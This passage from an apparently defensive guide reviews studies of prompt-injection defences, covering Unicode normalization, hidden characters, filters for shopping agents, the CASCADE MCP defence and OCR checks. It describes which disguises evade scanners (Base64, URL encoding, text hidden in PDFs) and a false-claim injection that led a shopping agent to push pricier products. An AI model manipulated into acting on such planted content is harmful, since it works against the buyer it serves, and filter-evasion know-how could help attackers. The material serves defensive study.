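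This test had no separate filter in front of the model, so it measures the benefit of the fourth step, giving the model cleaned text. Guo and Wei also found that, of the injections that still worked despite the defences, 31 percent used look-alike or zero-width characters inside blocks of code, which normalization can miss. An operator who exempts code from cleaning to avoid breaking programs is likely to have a similar gap.

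In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested a scanner that reads merchants' product descriptions before an AI shopping agent does. They list the kinds of disguise it caught.

| Disguise | Result |
|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Caught |
| Cyrillic and Greek look-alike letters | Caught |
| Full-width Latin letters | Caught |
| Characters written as HTML codes | Caught |
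| Code blocks and HTML comments | Caught |
| Instructions in six languages other than English | Caught |
| Identifiers split across several fields | Partly caught |
| Base64 encoding | Missed |
| URL encoding | Missed |

Base64 and URL encoding rewrite text as other visible characters, so cleaning up spaces can't recover the original. Louck and colleagues recommend decoding such text before scanning it, but did not test this.

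The list does not include no-break spaces or the number of trials. "Caught" does not necessarily mean that the scanner undid the disguise, because the scanner also looks for other signs, such as the name of a payment tool or several email addresses near a payment verb, which may remain readable when part of the text does not.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary shopping carts, but it wrongly blocked 12 percent of 50 difficult samples. These errors came mainly from Hebrew policy text, code examples and numbered tutorials, so they are not evidence that handling invisible characters causes false alarms.

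### Removing, flagging or blocking

An operator who finds an unusual character can remove it, flag the message for review, or block the message. Replacing a no-break space is usually harmless, since the model loses only a line-break hint, but blocking messages that contain one would reject a lot of ordinary writing. For a chatbot's answer, the operator can check a cleaned copy against the word list and show the user the original, since a person reads both versions the same way. A program that processes the answer should receive the cleaned copy.

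Joiners need more care because removing them can change a word's meaning. In Persian, نامه‌ای means "a letter". Without its zero-width non-joiner it becomes نامهای, which a reader would take as "names of". Lowry-Duda and colleagues note that joiners can also mark boundaries between words or parts of words in Arabic and Indic scripts. They expect joiners to become more common as software gets better at reading scanned pages in those scripts.

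Deleting the joiner from the emoji of a woman at a computer splits it into a woman and a laptop. Deleting tag characters turns the flag of England into a plain black flag, a loss that AWS considers acceptable for most businesses. A rule that allows the three standard flag sequences and removes all other tag characters would avoid most of this loss. AWS also describes how to block messages with tag characters through a Bedrock guardrail. The guardrail can't clean a message and pass it on, so AWS advises operators to test the guardrail for false alarms on their normal traffic.

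Flagging keeps the original text, but somebody has to read the flagged messages. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, which allows each request, blocks it, or refers it to a person. It blocked 1.5 percent of harmless requests, and either blocked or referred 11.7 percent.

CASCADE referred 68.5 percent of all requests for review, but roughly 70 percent of the 5,000 test samples were attacks, so a normal service would refer a much smaller share. It referred about 10 percent of harmless requests, which would mean 100,000 reviews for every million harmless messages. These figures cover all of CASCADE's checks, and a rule that flagged only stray tag characters would create far less work.

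### Checking several versions of a text

Cleaning can erase evidence that someone altered a message. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes inspecting both the raw and the normalized text and logging the code points that normalization drops. A run of 200 tag characters would then raise an alarm even if the cleaned message looked harmless. The paper also recommends matching the filter's tokenizer to the model's, since a tokenizer that converts unusual spaces can undo the benefit of giving the filter and the model the same text.

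CASCADE's standalone rule engine applies a similar idea by running 93 patterns on four versions of each text: the original, a normalized version, one with repeated characters compressed and one in lowercase. A match in any version counts towards the decision, which makes altered phrases easier to catch but also raises the risk of false alarms. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reported a false-alarm rate of 6.05 percent for the whole engine but did not separate the results by version, so the benefit of checking both raw and normalized text has not been measured. The block and referral rates above come from a larger pipeline with a different rule module.

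A filter can also turn a document into an image and read the visible words with optical character recognition (OCR), as Microsoft's email filter can. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) warns that a check of a PDF's stored text may miss words that appear only in its images, while a check based on OCR may miss hidden text in the file. If the filter reads the image but the model receives the stored text, the two versions can again differ.

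OCR output still needs cleaning. Lowry-Duda and colleagues note that OCR software sometimes adds zero-width spaces of its own.

### Injections written in plain words

Normalization can't stop an injection written in plain English letters with single ordinary spaces. Apart from changes to capitals or punctuation, it leaves the text the same, so the filter gives the same answer with or without normalization.

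Visible commands of this kind made up 49 percent of the injections that still worked after Guo and Wei applied their defences. Requiring citations worked best against them, reducing their success by 78 percent.

Some injections contain no command. Louck and colleagues added a false claim to product listings, such as a statement that the cheaper item had gone out of production and a more expensive one had replaced it. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the claim led the shopping agent to recommend the expensive product in 73.3 percent of 90 scenarios. A text filter has little to search for, because honest merchants write the same thing when it is true. The researchers instead had the system ask the buyer to confirm any purchase that cost more than the cheapest suitable product. The confirmation step exposed all 68 successful attacks they checked, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate premium purchases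 in which the buyer had not stated a budget.
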